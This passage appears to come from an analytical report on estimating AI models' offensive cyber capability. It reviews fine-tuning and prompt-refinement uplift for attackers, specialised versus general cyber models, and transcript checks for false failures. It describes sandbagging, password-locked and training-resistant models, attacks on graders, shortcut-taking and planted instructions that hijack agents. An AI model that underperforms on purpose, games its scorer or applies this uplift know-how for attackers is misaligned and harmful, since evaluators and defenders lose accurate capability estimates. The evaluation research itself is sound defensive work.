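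For cyber, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They tested the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The study has no similar comparison for cyber, so it cannot show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

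Training appeared to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the error bars of the old one. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cyber test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports on the release version, puts the cyber-trained model three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. Without help, every model scored zero on the ranges. The paper implies that hints produced some successes, but the model card reports none. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model did not reach High.

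Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small gain. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Removing refusals did not help with cyber because the original model had never refused the cyber tasks. Browsing did not help either. Even after training, 74% of the time the agent did not try to browse, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It managed time poorly, struggled with tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cyber training added little.

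The last explanation also suggests that a better scaffold might have helped. Scaffold changes often fix gross failures such as misunderstood time limits and commands that the software cannot parse, and the researchers used a basic scaffold. They tried letting the model choose between several possible next steps and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a precursor of o3. Neither added more than four percentage points. They did not test more elaborate scaffolds, which they acknowledge might improve performance.

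The tests could also have missed a real improvement. A range on which every model scores zero can't show progress short of a complete solution. The main measure on the challenges was pass@12. If training doubles the success rate on a task from 20% to 40% per attempt, pass@12 rises only from 93% to 99.8%, but an attacker who gets one chance at a live network becomes twice as likely to succeed.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts alone could take an attacker. They adjusted the usual formula to

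pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. That might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code on its own machines, they suggest, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

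The training data was also limited because it included no real zero-days, though it covered cryptography well. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations across both domains. OpenAI acted on 11 but declined to apply a stronger scaffold to every test because it expected little further gain.

The study is more convincing as a comparison between models than as an estimate of the worst case. Even with extra cyber training, gpt-oss did not overtake o3, which did not have that extra training and which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. This result is more reassuring about criminal groups, few of which could match OpenAI's training methods, than about a state with better data. The small gain may not apply to other models either. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team fine-tuned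 an open-weight model to tenth place on CyberGym, a public cyber benchmark, though the ranking does not show how much the training contributed.

### What an attacker can do for $36

Wei and colleagues assumed a much poorer attacker, with 8 GPU-hours of compute, costing less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. The attacker's only feedback came from the environment, including whether a submitted flag was correct. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways.

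| Option | What the attacker does | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the agent again after it fails | 8 GPU-hours buy up to 33 attempts at each task |
| Longer attempts | Gives the agent more turns | 8 GPU-hours buy five attempts of 50 turns, instead of 33 of 20 |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model revise the task prompt after each failure | 8 GPU-hours buy up to 15 rounds |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test |
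| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign how the agent works | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the final test |

The original agent solved 58% of the held-out InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt. Prompt refinement, which doesn't alter the weights, was the best option and raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The comparison favours prompt refinement because the improved agent had up to 15 attempts, while the original had one. But the extra attempts do not explain the whole gain, because prompt refinement also beat repeated attempts with an unchanged prompt.

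A short period of self-training on the model's 33 successful runs from the development tasks also improved its performance on the held-out tasks, both in one attempt and over several. Longer training raised the single-attempt score on the development tasks but lowered the score over many attempts, because the model's solutions became less varied.

In an invented example, a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the rest. Its expected score rises from 30% to 54% with one attempt per task, but falls from 97% to 60% with ten. An evaluator should therefore test both the original and the fine-tuned model with the number of attempts the attacker would have. If the attacker can switch between the models, the evaluator should also test a mix of attempts from both.

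Training becomes more attractive when the attacker cannot start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own machine, from those that retain the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks after several failures. They assume the attacker gets only one attempt at the second kind, and so cannot retry or refine the prompt. Allowing more turns per attempt stopped helping at 40, so any further gain would have to come from improving the agent in advance.

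The number of targets also matters, because training can be done once for many similar targets, whereas prompt refinement has to start afresh on each one. Collecting the successful runs and training on them took about 6 GPU-hours, or $27. That is about 75 cents for each of the 36 test tasks, but it would be less than a cent each for 3,600 similar targets. A budget that covers only a few tasks therefore makes training look less worthwhile than it would be for a criminal group that attacks many similar companies, provided that the gain carries over to those companies.

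These results come from one model on 36 high-school-level tasks, so the gain may not be the same size on harder tasks. The published error bars reflect variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, so they understate the uncertainty. Wei and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and outside expertise, both of which a better-equipped attacker could add.

### Open-weight models released in 2026

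A search found no similar cyber fine-tuning test of an open-weight model released in 2026, though one may exist. Evaluators have tested such models in other ways. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Its score on those tasks could therefore have risen only through added skill or better use of existing skill, not through removing refusals.

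The lack of newer tests is a serious gap. Wallace and colleagues attributed their small gain partly to gpt-oss's weakness as an agent, and models have become much better agents since August 2025. A stronger agent might gain more from cyber training, because it would succeed more often on hard practice tasks and so produce more successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reinforce. It might also gain less if its developer had already included similar tasks in its main training. The gpt-oss results don't show which effect would be larger for a 2026 model.

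### Unlocking a skill and teaching one

Fine-tuning may unlock a skill that the model already has but doesn't display, or teach it a new one. An attacker without access to the weights might unlock the same hidden skill with a prompt, so a score that depends on unlocking also indicates a risk from attackers who can only query the model. A skill that requires substantial new training is mainly a risk from attackers who can do that training. Only teaching can take the model beyond what it already knows, and it can continue for as long as the attacker has more useful data and compute.

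In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models to test how well fine-tuning could unlock them. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the skill each method missed, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

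On tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But training on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

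The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it surpassed the weaker model but often remained far below its own hidden ability, however many answers they used. Evaluators who train a new model on an older model's successful runs may therefore wrongly conclude that the new model lacks a skill that was only missing from the examples.

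Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked as long as the locked model's visible performance was good enough for it to find some correct answers. Training recovered much less on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very poor model. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable in cyber evaluations on the hardest attacks, for which human experts may also be unable to supply demonstrations.

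*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. Using prompts and transcripts, the second team classified one of five models correctly. When it trained the models, a single demonstration sharply raised the score of an underperforming model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. Training away refusals did not help, and neither did demonstrations of tasks on which the models were already trying. The last result agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for subjects that had never been locked. An evaluator who suspects hidden hacking skill should therefore use demonstrations of the specific hacking tasks where the model may be underperforming.

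Both studies used skills that researchers had hidden, and a skill hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many demonstrations. They also did not test large training runs that teach new skills, so their success at unlocking is little evidence of how far an attacker could extend a model. A model might also resist such training by avoiding the actions that the training would reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Exploration Hacking* with models they had trained to resist.

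The amount of data gives a rough indication of whether fine-tuning is unlocking a skill the model already had or teaching it a new one. A large jump after a few examples suggests that the model already had most of the skill. Gains that continue over thousands of varied examples are more likely to come from new learning. By this measure, the self-training by Wei and colleagues looks mainly like unlocking, since it used 33 examples, all of things the model had just done without help.

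### Whether a modest run can represent a state

A state service could spend far more on training than most evaluators, and might have better data and engineers. The objection is that if a modest training run produces no dangerous skill, that is weak evidence of what such a service could achieve. This applies even to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which had a seven-figure budget, because the state in the earlier example spent $50 million on training and a scaffold.

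One reply is that the evaluator can train at several budgets and measure the returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs costing $125,000, $250,000, $500,000 and $1 million score 40%, 43%, 46% and 49% on held-out tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds three percentage points. A budget of $50 million is about 5.6 doublings above $1 million, so it would give a score of about 66% if the trend continued. The four runs together cost $1.9 million, less than twice the cost of the largest alone. As with token budgets, if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, as they are here, a richer attacker could do better.

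A flat curve is weaker evidence, particularly with reinforcement learning. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but a 99.8% chance in 6,400. Small runs may therefore show no improvement, while a run a hundred times larger produces the first successes and the model starts to learn from them. The evaluator can check for this by measuring partial progress or by adding easier versions of the same tasks.

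The evaluator may also run out of training data before compute. If the evaluator trains for longer on the same 264 challenges, the score will probably level off once the model has learned what it can from them. Training on 66, 132 and then all 264 would show whether the number of challenges is the limit. If the score is still rising at 264, an attacker with thousands of challenges could probably do better.

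Goemans and colleagues warn that a state may have private data, and no such curve can measure the value of that data. Evaluators could narrow this gap by working with a government agency that holds similar data, or by having experts create new tasks that resemble it. Otherwise they have to rely on a safety margin, with little evidence about how large it should be.

The objection is therefore partly right. Measuring returns at several budgets improves on a single run because it makes the assumption about extra compute testable, but the assumption about private data remains a judgement. Published weights are harder to assess because attackers can keep training the model for years, with cheaper compute and methods that nobody has yet invented. Evaluators should state how long an estimate made at release is meant to hold.

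## Whether specialised cyber models outperform general ones

Security training can make a model better at hacking without making it the best model an attacker could use. An evaluator needs to know about both effects, because a reference attacker with a free choice will use whichever model works best. Three comparisons help:

- A specialised model against its own base, the model that received the security training. The difference in scores is what the training added.
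- A specialised model against the best general model of the same date. If the specialised model wins, an evaluator who tests only general models will underestimate the attacker.
- A specialised model against the next general model, which shows how long a lead lasts.

In published results, models given security training usually score well above their base models, at least when the base is small. They less often beat the best general model available at the time, and most reports that they do come from the organisations that built them. On the few tests that allow a comparison, later general models have outperformed the specialised ones.

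### Models trained by researchers

Two projects from August 2025 started from the same family of open-weight models, Qwen3. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved capture-the-flag challenges. One copy of a general model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, then played a competitor, while another copy, which could see the write-up, imitated the computer's responses. The researchers trained their models on 9,464 of these simulated runs. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same lead authors, used 658 working challenges instead of simulated ones, and trained models on 486 runs in which one of two general models had recovered the flag.

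*Pen-Strategist* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning to plan penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) presents alias3-micro, a small model from the security company Alias Robotics. It learned by having a larger open model correct its attempts. In the table, the number in each base model's name gives the model's size in billions of weights.

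| Project | Base model | Test | Base score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3-32B | 323 capture-the-flag tasks from three benchmarks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | The same three benchmarks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| *Pen-Strategist* | Qwen3-14B | A set of known capture-the-flag tasks | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| *CT0* | Qwen3.5-4B | 171 subtasks from Cybench | 7.6% | 21.1% |

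*Cyber-Zero* cleanly compares its trained model with the base model, because both used the same scaffold and had one attempt of up to 40 turns at each task. The trained model solved 108 tasks and the base model solved 71. Of the 37 extra tasks, 15 came from InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, and only five from Cybench, the professional set.

Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the scaffold rather than hacking skill, since the training examples imitated the scaffold's format. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a small software-engineering model that had solved none of the 323 tasks, and afterwards it solved 54. It had probably been failing to operate the scaffold, since it had failed even the high-school puzzles. The CTF-Dojo result also suggests that training partly brought out skills the models already had, because 486 examples raised the score almost as much as 9,464 did. However,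 the smaller set came from real challenges, so its examples may have been better.

The comparison with general models is less favourable. *Cyber-Zero*'s best model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, the model that produced its training examples. A model trained by imitation may not be able to do much better than the model it imitates. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains a local model to gain full control of Linux machines, argues that imitating a stronger model brings a model closer to it in style but not in capability. It therefore adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for taking control of the machine.

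General models soon scored much higher than specialised ones. *Cyber-Zero*'s best model solved 13.5% of the tasks on NYU CTF Bench, whereas Merves and colleagues later measured 59% for Claude 4.5 Opus. They used a different scaffold and better tools, but the tools would explain only a small part of the difference.

*Pen-Strategist* has one result that favours specialisation. On a second set of challenges, the trained model had 17 successes, slightly more than GPT-5 and over three times as many as its base model. But GPT-5 was nine months old when the paper appeared in May 2026. On the tasks in the table, the trained model was about two points behind GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

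Mayoral-Vilches also reports that a much larger specialised model, alias3-max, solved 56.1% of the Cybench subtasks, compared with 54.4% for the general model Mistral Large 4 and 29.2% for another, Claude Opus 5.5. The lead over Mistral Large 4 is only three subtasks. The lead over Opus 5.5 is large, but every model had a single attempt of five steps, far too little to show what a strong agent can do. UK AISI's agents were still making progress after tens of millions of tokens. The result therefore shows efficiency under a tight limit, and the scaffold may have affected even that ranking. An audit of another model's transcripts attributed that model's 5.3% score partly to how the scaffold read its answers.

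Specialisation can also make a model more vulnerable to instructions planted in the material it reads. In a test of this, alias3-micro responded with tool requests in 29 of 165 cases, while its base model never did. A defender could exploit this by planting instructions where an intruder's agent is likely to find them.

The distinction between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a general open-weight model whose main training included reinforcement learning on real vulnerabilities. The model received a program's source code and had to construct an input that triggered a specified flaw. A public project supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws for this purpose, compared with the 264 challenges in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. If a specialised model only matches a general model like this one, that doesn't show that security training is useless,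 because both models have had it.

### A benchmark that argues for specialised models

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument for specialisation, concluding that cybersecurity needs its own foundation models. They work for SuperIntel, and both specialised models in their study belong to the company. Both started from an unnamed open model with 80 billion weights. They did not test that base model, so their results cannot show what the training added.

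In one experiment, models judged whether each of 150 short pieces of source code contained a flaw. SuperIntel's Defense model judged 131 correctly (87.3%), and Codex 5.3, the best of six general models, judged 125 correctly (83.3%). With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to +12 percentage points, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

The Defense model's clearer advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. It flagged seven of the 72 harmless pieces, while the general models flagged between 11 and 33. But SuperIntel had trained it to answer "benign" when unsure, which also led it to miss some real flaws. It found 66 of the 78, while four of the general models found between 70 and 72. A company whose staff must check every report may well prefer the Defense model, but an attacker who can test suspected flaws automatically may prefer a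 model that finds more real ones.

In the other experiment, agents attacked five web applications without seeing the source code. The applications contained 118 known flaws.

| Set-up | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 17 |
| Added browser and security tools | 36 |
| The same tools, with a structured testing procedure for each kind of flaw | 83 |
| Fixed program that runs the procedure and confirms each flaw, without the added tools | 68 |

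The rise from 36 to 83, which Dahiya and colleagues treat as evidence for specialisation, shows the value of a specialised scaffold rather than a specialised model. All the counts in the table come from Claude Code, which runs on general models, and the counts were similar when the researchers put SuperIntel's models into the fixed program. The choice of general model also mattered, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws with the structured procedure. The paper's summary gives the general models lower coverage than the table does, at 4–8% with a plain prompt and 10–19% with tools, whereas the table's counts add up to 14% and 31%.

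Two other features of the study favour SuperIntel. Some of SuperIntel's training examples came from the benchmark's own applications, which would help its models when tested on those applications. The study also omits the strongest general models of the time, because Dahiya and colleagues' requests to run Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 were repeatedly denied on security grounds.

SuperIntel's Attack model avoided the refusals that interrupted GPT-5.4 in two or three of every five runs. This matters to a customer with an ordinary account, but an evaluator can remove the difference by testing a version of GPT-5.4 without safeguards. Dahiya and colleagues also report finding more than 100 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, but no general model searched the same code for comparison, so the total is weak evidence that specialisation helped. The study gives good reasons to use structured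 testing procedures, but it does not show that specialised models are better attackers.

### Commercial cyber models

OpenAI and Google both sell cyber versions of their general models, but trained them for different purposes. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), GPT-5.4-Cyber has fewer restrictions and additional capabilities, including analysing compiled software without its source code. The April announcement gives no scores, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 lacked this skill or had it but refused to use it.

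GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed three weeks later, was changed mainly to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the first preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and not expected to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote an exploit for a published vulnerability but declined to run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it. Evaluators can use such a version to measure GPT-5.5 without refusals, but its name is not a reason to expect more skill.

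OpenAI's researchers found 81 flaws in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests the model has considerable skill. But the count alone does not show how many flaws its base model, Astra, would have found with the same budget and permissions.

Google aimed more directly at skill. In the company's announcement, Popa and Flynn (2026) describe Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as a lightweight general model fine-tuned to find and validate vulnerabilities. Google prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them in its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). On a patching benchmark run by an outside company, the new model scored 47.2% and a leading general model scored 47.8%. The new model is much cheaper, so this is a good result for defenders, but the benchmark does not measure offensive skill.

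The claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber beats general models rests on CyberGym, a benchmark that uses vulnerabilities in real software. SC Media reports that the model scored 86.2%, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which includes frontier models for comparison, lists 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of 2.6 points.

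Such a small lead could come from the software around the model. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, notes that in CyberGym tests of the 3.5 version, Google's CodeMender software could call the model several times for one report. If Google tested the 3.8 version in the same way, the score reflects the model and CodeMender together. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that CyberGym's automatic check can also reject a correct answer if the official patch for the tested software was incomplete.

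Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* allows a more direct comparison because it runs many models in the same simple scaffold, a loop with only a command line. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 74.9%, and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model from Google, scored 77.2%. The benchmark is not independent, since Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, in 2025.

| Category | Number of tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Gemini 4 Argon |
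|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in code | 221 | 57.0% | 65.8% |
| Attacks on web interfaces for programs | 54 | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Web puzzles | 29 | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| Cloud services | 23 | 66.7% | 82.6% |

Wiz gives each category equal weight. Weighting each task equally instead increases Argon's lead from about two points to nearly six. Argon was also cheaper, at $0.77 per solved task against $1.62, so specialisation did not save money here. Still, the specialised model is lightweight, and it is impressive that it came this close to a flagship model. An evaluator would have to run the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same tasks to find out how much of the specialised model's performance came from security training.

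Wiz's results also show why scores from different scaffolds are a poor basis for ranking models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42.0% in the simple loop and 59.3% in Claude Code, a difference more than seven times the overall gap between Google's two models.

### Specialised systems around general models

AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws, makes a different argument for specialisation. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* credits the system with finding more than 275 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 30 of them critical, and says that the company leads Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the count depends on how much software each company searched and how many findings it reported, as well as on the quality of its system.

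AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested eight small open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight recognised the most prominent one, in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. But the models were given the relevant code, while an attacker first has to find it, often among hundreds of thousands of files. Recognising a flaw is also weak evidence of skill unless the model judges the corrected version of the same code to be safe. In Dahiya and colleagues' experiment, several general models flagged more than 60% of all samples as vulnerable.

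Fort's next test is more persuasive. He built a simple scanner and ran it over the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. It found the same flaw at up to 600 times lower cost, according to AISLE, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed and fixed. This shows that cheap models can help find real vulnerabilities without being told where to look, but not that they can turn those vulnerabilities into working attacks, which AISLE treats as a separate task.

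The models AISLE names as components of its system, such as gpt-oss and Qwen3, are general ones. Its results are therefore mostly evidence that a specialised system can get more out of a general model. AISLE seems to accept this when it says that "the system sets the ceiling". To separate the model's contribution from the system's, an evaluator has to test each model in each system. The following scores are invented.

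| | Plain scaffold | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 20% | 60% |
| Specialised model | 28% | 63% |

A vendor that compares its specialised model in its own specialised system with a general model in a plain scaffold would report a gain of 43 points. Replacing the general model with the specialised one adds only eight points in the plain scaffold and three in the specialised system. An attacker who can build the system would therefore gain little more from training a model for it.

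### What one general generation adds

Irregular tested two successive OpenAI models on the same sets of tasks, so its results show how much a new general model can improve on the last. The largest set, FrontierCyber, asks agents to break into current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
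| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, long simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

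Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, a gain of 23 percentage points. That is twice what *Cyber-Zero*'s training added to Qwen3-32B, and on much harder work, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. Astra solved 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol, and alias3-micro solved 2.8 times as many subtasks as its base model. But a weak model can improve a great deal by learning what stronger ones already do, whereas Astra improved on a model that was already near the frontier. Security training added little to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent.

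Other generations of general models improve much less on their predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had already discovered the most severe of the flaws that Sol found. A specialised version of GPT-5.5 that was modestly stronger than the original might therefore have stayed ahead of Sol, but it would have needed a much larger advantage to stay ahead of Astra. This makes it hard to predict from a single release how quickly general models will overtake specialised ones.

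The two reports also give different scores for the same model. Sol's success rates on the short tasks were 98%, 91% and 56% in the earlier report, four to six points higher than in the later one. On FrontierCyber, it solved 10% of an earlier set of 197 challenges and 15% of the later set of 226. If repeating a test can change a score by several points, a similar gap between two models' separately published scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

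### What attackers can get and what they use

An attacker may not be able to use the best general model. A criminal group that cannot get past the safeguards on closed models has to choose among open-weight ones, and its strongest option could be an open-weight model specialised for cyber tasks. That model would outperform the best closed models only if the specialised training made up for the capability gap between open and closed models.

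UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading open models of 2026 are four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks, but did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range. Open models may therefore be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

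The estimate may soon be out of date. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3, a far larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, once the weights were public. AISLE reports that Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on coding and agent benchmarks, but these scores cannot replace a cyber assessment.

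Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro. This would compensate for lower skill on tasks that V4-Pro completes occasionally, but not on those it never completes.

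The best-documented attackers, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used a general model through Claude Code. According to UK AISI, international warnings to act on cyber risk followed improvements in two general models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI observed in April 2026 that sophisticated scaffolds were getting stronger performance from existing models by using more compute. An attacker with a good scaffold may therefore see little reason to pay to train a specialised model.

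However, the evidence about which models attackers use is biased towards general ones. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. If an intelligence agency ran a specialised model on its own computers, no developer would see the prompts, and the victim might not be able to tell which model was used.

Public studies also cannot show how much a state could improve a frontier model by stealing its weights and training it privately, because the gains they report come mostly from small open models and public data. Outsiders do not know whether the result would be slightly or far better than the best general model. New general models tend to overtake specialised ones, but this is only limited reassurance, because a state that obtained the next general model could train that one too.

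### The controls a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests the specialised model against its exact base model and the strongest general model that the reference attacker could use. Testing them all in the same scaffold avoids mistaking the effect of a better scaffold for a difference between models. But training may have fitted the specialised model to that scaffold, as may have happened in *Cyber-Zero*. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test in at least one scaffold that the training did not imitate, and give each model the same amount of prompt tuning.

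The budget can be equal in tokens or in money. Equal tokens are better for measuring the effect of training on a single base, while equal money is closer to the attacker's choice between models of different sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small specialised model succeeds in 20% of attempts at $0.10 each and a large general model in 60% at $1. If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, ten attempts with the small model succeed with a probability of

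1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

so it is the better buy. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, ten attempts still solve only 20%, and the general model is better. The evaluator has to run the repeated attempts to find out which case applies.

The tasks should be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Zhuo and colleagues excluded overlaps with their tests from the security training data. *Cyber-Zero* left out write-ups from the competitions behind its tests, and CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that appeared in its tests. These exclusions do not control for solutions that may have been in the main training data of any of the models, including the base model.

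Evaluators should also examine how the successful training runs reached the answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo verified its training runs only by checking the flag. If some of those runs used a shortcut, training would have taught the model to look for similar shortcuts. That might raise its score on other puzzles without making it more dangerous to a real network.

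A fair comparison between a specialised model and its base needs refusals removed from both. Otherwise, a specialised model that has learned nothing new but no longer refuses could easily outscore its base, and its developer might attribute the gain to the security training.

Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect the difference between the models. If two models succeed about half the time, an evaluator needs roughly 1,600 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Giving both models the same tasks can lower this number, because neither model can get an easier set. Even so, Cybench's 40 tasks or the 150 code samples in Dahiya and colleagues' study are far too few to confirm a lead of a few percentage points.

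## Checking runs for false failures and false successes

A grader usually checks only whether the agent produced the right answer, so its result can misrepresent the agent's skill. A false failure is a failed run that doesn't reflect a lack of skill, such as one where the agent refused the task. It makes the score too low, but the score is still a valid lower bound on the agent's capability. A false success, such as a run where the agent found the solution online, can make the score too high to serve as a lower bound. To find either error, evaluators have to examine the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands, and the output it received.

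| Error | Usual sign in the transcript | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology or policy warning where a command should be | Rerun with a version that doesn't refuse |
| Broken tool or task | The same error in every model's runs | Have a person solve the task with the same tools |
| Exhausted context | The agent repeats finished work, or the log stops in mid-task | Rerun with more context or better summaries |
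| Early surrender | A long closing message, then no more commands | Rerun with a prompt to keep trying |
| Sandbagging | Possibly none | Train the model on demonstrations |
| Leaked answer | The agent reads the flag in a place the designer forgot to protect | Remove the leak and rerun |
| Memorised solution | A correct answer after very little investigation | Test on newer or altered tasks |
| Unintended shortcut | Success without the step that the task was meant to test | Close the shortcut and rerun |
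| Attack on the scorer | Commands aimed at the test software or its host machine | Isolate the scorer and rerun |

### False failures in 6,390 transcripts

In a 2025 case study, UK AISI looked for false failures in ordinary test results. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The newest model from each developer had solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

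The most serious problem was refusals by a model that UK AISI labelled B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were refusals. It typically entered them through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader treated each refusal as a wrong flag, so B4 would have looked bad at hacking from its pass rate alone. Another model, B5, refused less often, but 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the request had broken the developer's usage policy.

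Refusals distort a capability estimate more when they are concentrated on particular tasks. If a model refuses 30% of attempts at random, it will almost never refuse all ten attempts at the same task, so its best-of-ten score will barely fall. If it refuses the same 30% of tasks every time, the evaluator learns nothing about the model's ability to do them. Evaluators should therefore count refusals for each task as well as overall.

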